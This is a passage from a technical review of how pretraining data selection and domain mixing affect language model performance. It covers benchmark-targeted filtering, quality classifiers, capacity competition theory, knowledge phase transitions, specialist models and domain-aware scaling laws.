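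The declines probably occurred because the text selected to resemble HellaSwag contained fewer of the facts needed to answer TriviaQA questions. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so selecting more of one kind of text left less room for the rest. The declines therefore do not show that text resembling HellaSwag damages a model's knowledge. They still count as interference, defined as a measured decline, and the result is the same for a developer with a fixed budget. But adding the missing text and training for longer might reverse them, which would not be true if the HellaSwag text were harmful in itself.

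### Selecting for many tasks at once

Targeting all ten benchmarks gave the best average, 62.3, and a score among the top four on every benchmark. However, the jointly targeted model scored 4.1 points below the MMLU specialist on MMLU and 8.4 points below the TriviaQA specialist on TriviaQA. The benefit also varied widely between tasks. On a second pool of web text, the data selected for all ten tasks matched the ARC-Easy score of unselected data with about a tenth of the compute, but needed more than half of the compute to match its WinoGrande score. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is in particular documents, as scientific facts are, and less well when it is spread through ordinary prose.

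Selecting data for ten benchmarks gave the best average on those ten but no improvement on 39 others. The researchers trained models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the original ten and the other 39, which included reading comprehension, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Models trained on data selected for the ten averaged 66.5 on those ten and 44.2 on the 39, where unselected data also gave 44.2. Data selected for the 39 gave averages of 65.0 on the ten and 46.4 on the 39. DCLM-Baseline, the filter built from Reddit explanations and instruction-following examples, gave 64.8 and 46.3.

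Selecting data for the ten benchmarks tied with unselected data overall, but it raised scores on the held-out language-understanding tasks by 3.5 points and lowered them on the symbolic problems by 1.7. On the second pool, which includes web pages rephrased by a language model, the same kind of selection scored 48.5 on the 39 benchmarks, compared with 45.0 for unselected data and 50.6 for data selected for the 39 themselves. In this pool, data selected for the standard benchmarks therefore also helped with the held-out ones, though less than data selected for a broader set of targets.

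The benefit seems to come from the breadth of the target. When the researchers added the 39 benchmarks to the target in random order, scores on the original ten hardly changed between one and five targets, then rose steadily as more were added. Even this broad target lowered scores on some tasks. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the model trained on the selected data scored 58.3 on HellaSwag, compared with 60.5 for unselected data, and 79.4 on PIQA, compared with 80.7.

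Selecting web pages that resembled a reputable source worked much less well than targeting a broad set of tasks. In the smaller runs, pages that resembled Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9 on the ten benchmarks, about the same as no selection, and pages that resembled GitHub code gave 52.3. Targeting the 39 benchmarks gave 60.9. Pages that resembled generated mathematics exercises came close, at 60.4, which would be hard to predict from the subjects alone.

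Equally good selections can also contain very different documents. DCLM-Baseline and the selection for the 39 benchmarks scored nearly the same but shared only 32 per cent of their documents. The two BETR selections, for the ten benchmarks and for the 39, shared 47 per cent and produced models with different strengths. Chance would give an overlap of at most 10 per cent. So there is probably no single set of excellent documents that every good filter approaches. Many documents seem to be interchangeable, so a list of the best ones for a task is little help in identifying others that would have worked as well.

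An independent test found that mixing data selected for different benchmarks can give worse results than random selection. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Using BETR to select data for one benchmark at a time raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 3.9 points over random selection, which confirms the main result. But splitting the budget equally among the six selections and mixing the data lowered the average score to 0.5 points below random, with TriviaQA falling from 15.6 to 11.6.

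This procedure was cruder than the original joint targeting, which scores every document against all the questions at once. When several selections shared a document, the mixture also kept the duplicates. The researchers' own method lost less from mixing. It identifies the units in an existing language model that respond most strongly to the target questions, then selects documents that activate the same units. Its gains over random selection were 4.7 to 5.0 points for single targets and 2.7 to 3.6 points for the mixture. How much a general model loses by serving six tasks therefore depends on the selection method as well as on how much the tasks differ.

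### Looser selection for larger models

To estimate how the best share of the data to keep grows with the size of the training run, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared keeping 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of the second pool when selecting for the ten benchmarks. It fitted the formula

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage to keep and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies F by about 5.6. If this holds, the conflict between targets should become milder as models grow, because generous selections for two different tasks leave out less of what either task needs. The researchers suggest that lighter filtering and diverse targets might together remove the conflict at sufficient scale.

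Some of their other results fit this expectation. The advantage of the jointly targeted data over unselected data, averaged over the ten benchmarks, fell from 6.3 points after 140 billion tokens to 3.2 points after 1.4 trillion. But the formula is uncertain. On the original pool the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, so a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the best share by only 2.6. For a model of fixed size trained on increasing numbers of tokens, the exponent was 0.13. The models used to fit the formula took no more than about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, so the estimate of 30 per cent at 10²³ is an extrapolation.

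Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked for the same trend using ordinary quality filters and found no clear one after accounting for noise. They think the extrapolation probably explains the difference. Their models were also small, mostly 350 million parameters, and the two teams scored documents differently, so neither result rules out the other.

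### What a quality classifier selects

Developers commonly select web text with a quality classifier instead of a list of benchmarks. They train the classifier to distinguish a small collection of trusted text from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it rates most likely to belong to the trusted collection. GPT-3, Llama and DCLM-Baseline all relied on some version of this method. The term "quality" suggests a single property, which would make the same pages good for every task.

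Nait Saada and colleagues tried several trusted collections, including mathematical web pages, instruction-following examples and the ARC-Easy questions themselves. Keeping a smaller, higher-rated share of the web generally improved the score on ARC-Easy, but it did not reliably improve the model's predictions of the trusted text. As selection became stricter, the loss on the trusted text usually fell and then rose. With two of the collections, strict selection left the loss higher than no selection did.

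The explanation lies in what the classifier measures. Write p_H(x) for the probability of a page x in the trusted collection and p_L(x) for its probability in the web pool. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the page the score

s(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_L(x)),

which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose page A has a probability of 0.02 in the trusted collection and 0.04 in the pool, and page B has 0.01 and 0.001. Page A is twice as typical of the trusted text, but it scores 0.33 and page B scores 0.91, because B is so unlike the rest of the web. The filter therefore does more to keep out typical web text than to reproduce the trusted collection.

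In effect, this also filters the trusted collection. The researchers divided one collection into tenths by classifier score. Stricter selection steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. Fine-tuning a model on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from the whole collection did not. In another experiment, they built a very large "trusted" collection by filtering the web once, then used it to train a second classifier. A model trained on the pages the second classifier rated highest scored 53.8, compared with 50.1 for a model trained directly on the large collection. So collecting more trusted text is not always the best use of effort.

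None of the trusted collections was best for all tasks, though the combination behind DCLM-Baseline did well on all of them. KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich documents, helped most on science questions. Scores at this model size are noisy, so small differences between collections mean little. But the researchers also found that different classifiers selected pages resembling different benchmarks. The classifiers learned some patterns unrelated to quality. For example, one favoured short documents because its trusted examples were short.

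Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of whether one dataset is cleaner than another. A model trained on the cleaner dataset should have a lower loss on the dirtier text than a model trained on the dirtier text itself. This is possible because training is imperfect, and clean examples can be easier to learn from. Datasets with varying proportions of scrambled documents mostly passed the test, as a model trained on a less scrambled set was usually better at predicting the more scrambled ones. Web pages sorted by a quality classifier failed it, because training on pages with middling ratings gave a lower loss on the top 5 per cent than training on the top 5 per cent did. A classifier's ranking may therefore be useful for particular benchmarks without being a ranking of general quality.

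Different notions of quality also improve different things. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes QuRating, a project in which models trained on pages selected for writing style predicted text best but improved little on tasks over uniform sampling. Another project, Meta-rater, learned how to combine several quality ratings and gave the most weight to educational value. Yet educational value did not help in Xing and colleagues' code experiment. When GPT-4o rated the samples for it from 1 to 5, the average influence score fell between ratings of 1 and 4, although it rose for HumanEval in Java. Both differences were tiny. A rating that works for web pages and science questions therefore may not work for code.

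### Does removing noise help every task?

Even so, shared usefulness may be the more important fact. Much of the web is spam, broken formatting and repetition, which seems bad for any task, and removing it might matter more than choosing among the remaining pages. Nait Saada and colleagues themselves conclude that filtering is mainly valuable for removing bad data at scale. *TBDFiltering* (2026) provides some support, reporting that models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a uniform sample.

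Other filters have had broad benefits, but with exceptions. FineWeb-Edu, which selects pages for their educational value, raised four of the six scores in the 1.2-billion-parameter experiment by between 2.6 and 5.8 points. It lowered the score for story completion by 1.2 points and the score for pronoun resolution by 0.3. With 140 billion tokens of training, DCLM-Baseline beat unselected data on nine of the ten standard benchmarks. With 1.4 trillion tokens, it did so on only six, with the largest gains on MMLU and the two ARC tests. The four declines were within the normal variation between runs, so they suggest a lack of benefit more than they suggest harm.

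What counts as noise also depends on the model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five common filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the standard archive of web pages. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it helped, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample remained worse than most of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five.

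They also added deliberately bad text, including extra web documents with their words in random order. These scrambled documents hurt the smallest model however long it trained, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them, except at the largest amount, eight times the original sample. Scrambling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model with enough capacity can learn something from it. Another kind of bad text, strings of random letters, contains no such information, but the harm from it also shrank as the models grew.

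The experiment favours unfiltered data in one respect, because the strictest filter kept only 2.1 per cent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, and a model trained repeatedly on so little text soon stops improving. A developer with trillions of clean tokens has less need to repeat data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole of a 240-trillion-token crawl might become better than a filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, more than ten million times the compute of the largest BETR runs. For any model developers could train now, removing obvious rubbish is still likely to help with most tasks.

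But noise can't explain the conflicts between targets. BETR selected its documents from a pool that had already passed through the RefinedWeb filters, which remove non-English pages, excessive repetition and much other noise. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, those filters removed 87 per cent of the tokens. Among pages that pass such filters, the ones that most improve HellaSwag scores still barely improve MMLU scores.

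## Why some data helps widely and some only its own task

In the experiments described so far, documents that explained a method tended to help with many questions, while documents that stated a fact helped with few. Selecting text for most other benchmarks also lowered scores on factual recall. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, propose a theory that could account for both findings. All kinds of text draw on the same common skills, such as basic grammar, but each domain also has rare skills of its own. A model has room for only some of the rare skills, so learning more of one domain's leaves less room for those of other domains.

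### Learning skills in order of frequency

The theory builds on the quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow, although particular abilities often appear suddenly. In their model, knowledge consists of separate pieces called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not. A quantum may be a fact, a procedure such as adding two numbers, or some other basic skill. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, because these lower the average loss the most. The frequencies follow a power law: the kth quantum in this order is useful for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

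Suppose that lacking a quantum always costs the same amount of loss wherever the text calls for it. After a network has learned the n most common quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)), summed over k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, and the loss follows the same power law in size. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia model, so doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 5.6 per cent.

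They also trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles that appeared with very different frequencies. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. Because the networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, the average loss fell smoothly. So the mechanism can produce the familiar curves, at least with data built to suit it. In real text, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one, which suggests that most predictions depend on several quanta together. Researchers still find the simplification useful. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why a more expressive architecture should improve faster with scale.

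### Dividing capacity between domains

Dai and Zheng give each domain its own list of skills, ranked by frequency. The first H skills are the same in every list, and after that no skill appears in more than one. They call this a "shared head" and a "disjoint tail". A model with capacity N can learn N different skills. If it learns the first xᵢ skills on the list for domain i, its loss on that domain is

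Lᵢ = cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Eᵢ,

where cᵢ is the cost of missing skills, bᵢ describes how quickly skills become rarer down the list, and Eᵢ is the loss that no model could remove. Training reduces the average loss on the mixture. Dai and Zheng therefore assume that it ends with the division of capacity that minimises

h₁c₁x₁^(−b₁) + h₂c₂x₂^(−b₂) + …,

where hᵢ is the mixing weight of domain i. Shared skills count only once towards the capacity. The resulting trade-off is what they call capacity competition, though nothing in the model makes a choice. Gradient steps simply reduce the errors that contribute most to the average loss.

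A simplified example, invented for illustration, has two domains, law and medicine, with no skills in common. Set all the constants to 1, leave out the irreducible loss and let the model have room for 100 skills. Training then minimises

h₁/x₁ + h₂/x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 100.

At the minimum, moving a little capacity from law to medicine gains nothing, so h₁/x₁² equals h₂/x₂². Each domain's capacity is therefore proportional to the square root of its mixing weight. Equal weights give each domain 50 skills and a loss of 0.020. Weights of 0.9 for law and 0.1 for medicine give law 75 skills and medicine 25, with losses of about 0.013 and 0.040. The loss on medicine doubles even though the legal texts contradict nothing in the medical texts.

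Now suppose that 40 of the skills are common to both domains. With equal weights, the model can learn 70 skills for each, and both losses fall to 0.014. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it learns 100 skills for law and only the 40 shared ones for medicine, with losses of 0.010 and 0.025. The low weight still raises the loss on medicine, but far less than before, because the model now learns some of the skills it needs for medicine from legal text. Legal data can thus help medicine through common skills while harming it through rare ones.

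Capacity competition alone has an implausible consequence. The best training mixture would always match the developer's priorities exactly, so anyone who cared equally about law and medicine should train on equal amounts of both. In practice the best weights often differ from the priorities. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for the amount of data, which they derive from a simpler kind of model, linear regression:

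Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ (D hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ,

where D is the total amount of training data and Aᵢ and aᵢ describe how hard the domain is to learn. Even a skill that fits into the model remains imprecise until the model has seen enough examples of it. More data reduces this noise, and a harder domain needs more of it. In the version of the example without shared skills, suppose noise adds 0.001/h₁ to the loss on law and 0.004/h₂ to the loss on medicine. The average of the two losses is then lowest with weights of about 0.42 for law and 0.58 for medicine.

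To test the theory, Dai and Zheng used 64 existing one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. They fitted the constants to some of the models and predicted the losses of the rest. The average error was 2.06 per cent with capacity competition alone and 1.53 per cent with the noise term. The best of four earlier formulas, which were not based on such a theory, had an error of 2.21 per cent. That formula has 595 constants for 17 domains, mostly to describe how each domain affects each of the others, while the new formula has 51 with capacity alone and 85 with the noise term. Its accuracy with so few constants suggests that domains affect one another largely through a common limit. But the version with capacity alone is only slightly more accurate than the earlier formula, and a different common limit, such as the number of training steps, might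 also fit the losses well.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, looked for signs that larger models divide their capacity between domains differently. They trained small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For knowledge the ratio was 4.3. If each domain kept a fixed share of the capacity, the two ratios should be similar, so the large model seems to use a bigger share for knowledge. This reasoning assumes that both losses fall at similar rates as capacity increases, which the experiment did not establish separately.

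### When a domain gets no capacity at all

In the first version of the example, the model gave medicine some capacity even at a low weight, because the most common medical skills were worth learning. If a domain's skills are all equally rare, none may be worth learning at a low weight, and the domain's share of capacity can jump from zero to a large amount as its weight rises.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They wrote these details into short biographies with varied wording, mixed them with educational web text and trained models on 32 billion tokens. A model passed if it could complete a sentence about a person with exactly the right detail.

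With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing at mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.25, and began to improve steadily only above 0.3. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero up to a weight of 0.3, then reached 80 per cent at 0.4. Much longer training did not make up for a low weight. At 0.2, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, as did the larger one after about 200 times. The researchers found similar thresholds in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump isn't just a result of counting exact answers.

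Gu and colleagues compare the trained model to a knapsack packed with the most valuable items that fit. The value of a unit of capacity is how much it lowers the average loss. Each additional unit spent on web text lowers the loss by less, because the model learns the most common patterns first. The value stays constant for the biographies, since all their facts are equally frequent. To minimize the average loss, the model should therefore use all its capacity for web text until another unit would lower the loss more on biographies, and then use any additional capacity for biographies until it has learned them all.

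Another invented example shows how sudden the change can be. Suppose the loss on web text is 1/x when the model uses x units of capacity for it. Each unit used for biographies lowers the loss on them by 0.0004, and 40 units are enough to hold them all. With 100 units in total, the model learns no biographies at any mixing weight up to 0.2. At 0.3 it uses about 24 units for them, and at 0.41 it learns them all. Enlarging the model has an even sharper effect. At a weight of 0.2, a model with 100 units learns none of the biographies, but one with 140 units learns all of them.

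The argument also predicts the threshold frequency below which a model fails to learn a fact. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), the value of one more unit of capacity falls as M^(−(α+1)), and the threshold should fall at the same rate. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 for the threshold, and observed 1.152. At that observed rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 times as rare, compared with the predicted 19 times. Three families of open models showed a similar pattern on PopQA, although the researchers had to use Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data.

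A large batch of accurate, relevant biographies can have negative data value, even for a test of biographical facts, if adding it makes every biography too rare to learn. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them even at a weight of 0.3, which already damaged its other abilities. Randomly discarding 37.5 per cent of the biographies left recall near zero, but discarding 44 per cent raised it to 39.8 per cent, with acceptable damage elsewhere, because the remaining ones appeared more often.

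The score for a whole natural domain is unlikely to show such clear thresholds. Wikipedia, for example, contains facts and explanations that vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so the overall score on it may rise smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) attributes the threshold to the share of relevant data in each training step, so limited capacity may not be the cause. In this account, a skill with several parts develops only if the relevant examples build it up faster than the rest of the data erodes it. Below a critical share, the model makes almost no progress, however long it trains. Both explanations fit Gu and colleagues' experiment, in which long training failed. They differ on whether a low mixing weight fails because the capacity is more useful elsewhere or because the model keeps losing what it has begun to learn.

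### Does interference shrink as models grow?

If domains interfere because they compete for capacity, the interference should shrink in larger models. In the first example, equal weights gave a loss of 0.020 on law, while a model trained only on law would use all 100 units and reach 0.010. With ten times the capacity, these losses become 0.002 and 0.001. The gap falls from 0.010 to 0.001, though the general model's loss is still twice that of the law-only model.

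Real losses fall much more slowly with model size than in the example, so the harm from interference should too. A tenfold increase in size would reduce that harm by only 17 per cent with Michaud and colleagues' exponent of 0.083, and by about half with Gu and colleagues' 0.283. So even on this theory, interference should persist over a wide range of model sizes.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare pairs of tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. The tasks ranged in frequency from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. These models also solved examples they had never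 seen, so they had done more than memorize answers.

The researchers then measured how far ordinary text disturbed the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They compared the gradients from ordinary text and from the task using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two gradients after scaling both to length one. The average was 0.10 in a model of 20 million parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in a model of one billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The trouble in the small model probably comes from the wide variation, which means that ordinary text repeatedly pushed these neurons one way or another. A positive average would by itself help the task.

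In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept model size and the number and overall frequency of task examples constant, but supplied the examples in larger groups, further apart. The models learned the task less well, which is harder to explain by capacity alone. The researchers suggest that a small model partly learns a rare task, then loses it as common text overwrites the change. A larger model has enough capacity to handle the common tasks well, so these produce weak gradients, and the rare skill can survive until the next example. On this account, capacity matters largely because it slows forgetting, which combines the two explanations for the threshold. However, the evidence comes from artificial tasks three tokens long, and the largest model was small by current standards.

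### Specialists against generalists

The theory also predicts that a specialist will beat a generalist of equal size on the specialist's domain. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, using models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. They divided a large web collection into about 260,000 clusters of similar text. For each specialist, they drew training text from the clusters in the proportions found in a small sample of the target domain. The generalist trained on the web collection in its original proportions.

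On medical articles, the specialist had a perplexity of 6.88 and the generalist 8.96. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the specialist's loss was 0.26 lower. The specialist predicted 97 per cent of the medical texts better than the generalist, but it was worse on 96 per cent of general web text. Specialists for programming questions and encyclopaedia articles also beat the generalist on their own domains. On the ARC science questions, a specialist with 1.3 billion parameters beat a generalist with 6.7 billion. Specialists had an advantage at all three sizes tested, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, as expected if the generalist's disadvantage shrinks only slowly with size.

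These results don't isolate the effect of capacity, because the specialist also saw far more relevant text in the same number of tokens. In Dai and Zheng's formula, the extra relevant text would lower the noise term even if capacity were unlimited. The specialist also didn't always score higher. On a test of recognising correct solutions in mathematics and programming, a model trained for three targets together scored 70.9, while the model trained for that test alone scored 70.1.

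Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of model capacity in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They trained a model with 12.9 million parameters on two made-up phonebooks of 80,000 entries each. They varied how long the model trained on both phonebooks before they split it into two copies and continued training each copy on one phonebook. Spending most of the budget on joint training made recall collapse when the phonebooks shared half their entries or none, but longer joint training was always better when the phonebooks were identical. With a sufficient budget, two separate models memorised both phonebooks perfectly.

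Seto and colleagues conclude that two phonebooks contain too much information for one model. A rough calculation makes this less certain. Each entry has a random 22-digit number, or about 73 bits, so two distinct phonebooks contain about 11.7 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can store about two bits per parameter, which would give this model a capacity of about 26 million bits. The joint model may therefore have failed partly because it learned too slowly, which would fit the explanation based on training dynamics.

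Seto and colleagues' experiments with real text provide good evidence for shared skills. They divided a web corpus into 16 clusters and trained a specialist model on each, varying how long the specialists first trained together as one model. At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists with no joint training did much worse than a generalist with the same total training budget. With a budget of 720 billion tokens, the best arrangement was to train one model on 340 billion, then split it into 16 copies and train each on about 24 billion more. The specialists' perplexity was on average 9.3 per cent better than the generalist's on five specialised domains, including law, mathematics and code.

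The fitted formula also suggests that larger models need more joint training before it helps to split them into specialists. Models of 125 million parameters did best with no joint training. This fits the idea that a small model soon runs out of capacity for several domains, while a large one can keep learning from all of them. But the specialists have one advantage in this comparison, since 16 models have 16 times as many parameters in total, even though each answer uses only one model.

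### Separating skills within one model

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that the experts in a standard model tend to specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation, rather than in subjects. If they divided by subject, mathematics and history would rarely compete for the same parameters. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores on that subject fell by about 10 points.

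They then trained a model of the same design in which all the tokens in a document had to use the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts for subjects such as mathematics and code emerged without any labels, and keeping just a quarter of the experts now lowered performance by only about one point. With all its experts, the new model scored 42.8 on MMLU and 12.0 on school mathematics problems, compared with 42.4 and 13.9 for the standard model. Rare skills can therefore be much easier to separate than they appear in an ordinary model. But separating them brought no general improvement, so interference between subjects was probably not the main limit on this model. Its 14 billion total parameters may have left enough room for all the subjects.

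Another approach is to train the specialists separately and combine them afterwards. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from an assistant with 7 billion parameters and trained specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They then combined these with the original as experts in one larger model and trained a router. The table compares the merged model with a single 7-billion-parameter model that they retrained, including mid-training, on all the subjects.

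| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Specialist in that subject | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 |
| Specialists joined by a router | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| One model retrained on everything | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

Joining the specialists preserved nearly all their abilities. The jointly trained model did slightly worse on safety, as the theory predicts, but it matched the specialists in mathematics and tool use and beat the code specialist by 9.2 points. The code result is a clear exception to the rule that specialists do better. It may reflect transfer between subjects, although the specialists were also trained differently, with some of their layers kept fixed during mid-training.

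Averaging the specialists' parameters after training doesn't reliably combine their abilities. When Morrison and colleagues averaged specialists that had gone through mid-training, the merged model scored 6.5 overall, compared with 31.3 for the original assistant. Averaging can work better when the models have some training in common. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), no weighting of two narrow specialists recovered the abilities of both, while models that had each trained on a mixture combined well over a wide range of weights.

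Reinforcement learning has produced conflicting results on training with several subjects at once. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a model trained on several subjects beat a mathematics specialist on 16 of 30 competition problems and lost on 11. But in *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model improved less when trained on four subjects together than when trained on each separately. The choice of subjects and the training method apparently matter as much as the number of subjects.

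### Overlap, dependence and conflict between skills

Dai and Zheng's theory assumes that rare skills never overlap between domains, which is untrue, since an unusual statistical technique may be useful in both medicine and economics. They argue that overlap does little harm to their predictions. If several domains teach a skill, its total frequency stays fairly stable when the mixing weights change, so the model learns it either in most mixtures or in none. In a test on synthetic data, their formula remained accurate when up to 40 per cent of the rare skills were shared.

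The argument is weaker when only two of many domains share a skill, because a developer may reduce the weights of both. A formula can also predict losses well while leaving out much of what matters for transfer, such as whether a rare skill in algebra also helps with programming. In the theory, more data for one domain can help another only through the common skills, and Dai and Zheng assume that the model has already learned all of those. The formula therefore can't show which specialised domains help each other. Measuring that requires experiments with particular domains and benchmarks.

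Skills also build on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, so it does not describe how simple skills combine into complex ones. If solving equations depends on arithmetic, an arithmetic example is worth more than its direct effect on the loss, because it also prepares the model to learn from later examples of equations. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes several rival accounts of the order of learning, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If that account is right, a developer who cares about only one task would still have a reason to train on varied text.

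The order of learning also affects predictions about training time. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts well how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. In an alternative, the domino model, learning of each skill starts only when the previous skill is complete. This model predicts that the loss falls at the same rate with size and with steps, which seems closer to published results, though it also fails in some cases.

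Finally, some interference may arise because two tasks require different responses to the same question, rather than because the model has limited capacity. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* also combined a model that gave short, direct answers with one that reasoned at length. The merged model was meant to switch between these styles on request, but it settled into one of them. A larger model would have the same conflict unless it also learned to recognise which style the user wanted.

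## How kinds of data help or hinder each other in a mixture

Developers usually decide how much code, mathematics, web text or French to include rather than choosing individual documents, and the effect of each choice depends on the rest of the mixture. Data from one domain can interfere with learning from another just because the model's capacity is limited, but it can also make the other data more useful.

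### Domains that are worth more together

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of word problems, and adding either code or mathematics to its training data raises the score to 51. If the two effects were additive, adding both would raise it to 52. If adding both raises it to 54 instead, the effects are non-additive, because mathematics adds three points when the data already includes code but only one when it doesn't.

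Interactions between domains complicate any estimate of data value. Suppose two domains each add one point to a model's score when used alone, but four points when used together. Testing each domain alone gives a total of two points, which is too low. Removing each domain from the full mixture gives three points for each, or six in total, which is too high. The Shapley value averages the two estimates for each domain, giving each two points and the correct total of four, though like any single score it doesn't show the interaction.

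An experiment in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) suggests how two kinds of data can help each other. The task was to follow a chain of relationships between people and name the person at the end. The training data contained plain statements of single facts and worked examples of following a chain. The statements covered every fact, but the worked examples covered only some. On questions that needed at least one fact missing from the worked examples, mixtures of the two kinds of data did better than either kind alone in all the settings shown. Presumably the model learned the facts from the statements and learned how to combine them from the examples.

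Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, found a similar pattern in programming. He trained small models on a mixture that was always 70 per cent ordinary Python and filled the other 30 per cent with more Python, programming instructions with answers, generated puzzles, or a mix of instructions and puzzles. The puzzles included predicting the output of a tiny program and finding a route through a grid. He then gave every model the same short fine-tuning on the programming instructions. The model trained only on ordinary Python solved 16.5 per cent of HumanEval problems within 20 attempts. Filling the 30 per cent with puzzles gave 15.9 per cent, and filling it with instructions gave 19.5. Three parts instructions to one part puzzles gave 22.6, compared with the 18.6 predicted by a weighted average of the instructions-only and puzzles-only results.

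The best mixture beat the instructions alone by only five problems out of 164, so the ideal proportions are uncertain. The difference was clearer when the models had only five attempts at each problem.

Progress on the puzzles was also a poor guide to their usefulness for HumanEval. More examples measurably improved learning of 10 of the 12 kinds of puzzle, but puzzles alone didn't help with HumanEval. Rubin also tried an automatic scheduler that favoured whichever data was expected to reduce its own loss the most. The scheduler cut the instructions to just over 1 per cent of the variable portion, and HumanEval scores ended 2.4 to 11.0 points below those of comparable fixed mixtures.

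### A scaling law that distinguishes domains

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of its training data. A common version is

L = L∞ + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other constants come from fitting the formula to existing models, separately for each benchmark. This law treats every token alike, so it predicts the same loss whether the tokens are novels or Python programs.

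Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, replace the last term with

B D^(−β) × Π (uₖD)^(−γₖuₖ),

where uₖ is the mixing weight of domain k and the symbol Π means multiplying together the factors for all the domains. The coefficient γₖ describes how the domain affects the benchmark in question. Collecting the powers of D shows that the exponent β has become β + Σ γₖuₖ. A domain with a positive coefficient therefore makes the loss fall faster as the data grows. A negative coefficient slows the fall, and a large enough one would reverse it. For HumanEval, the coefficient is +1.34 for mathematics and −0.45 for web text, so moving 10 per cent of the tokens from web text to mathematics raises the exponent by 0.1 × (1.34 + 0.45), or about 0.18.

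A further version adds an effect for each pair of domains. It replaces D in D^(−β) with an effective number of tokens:

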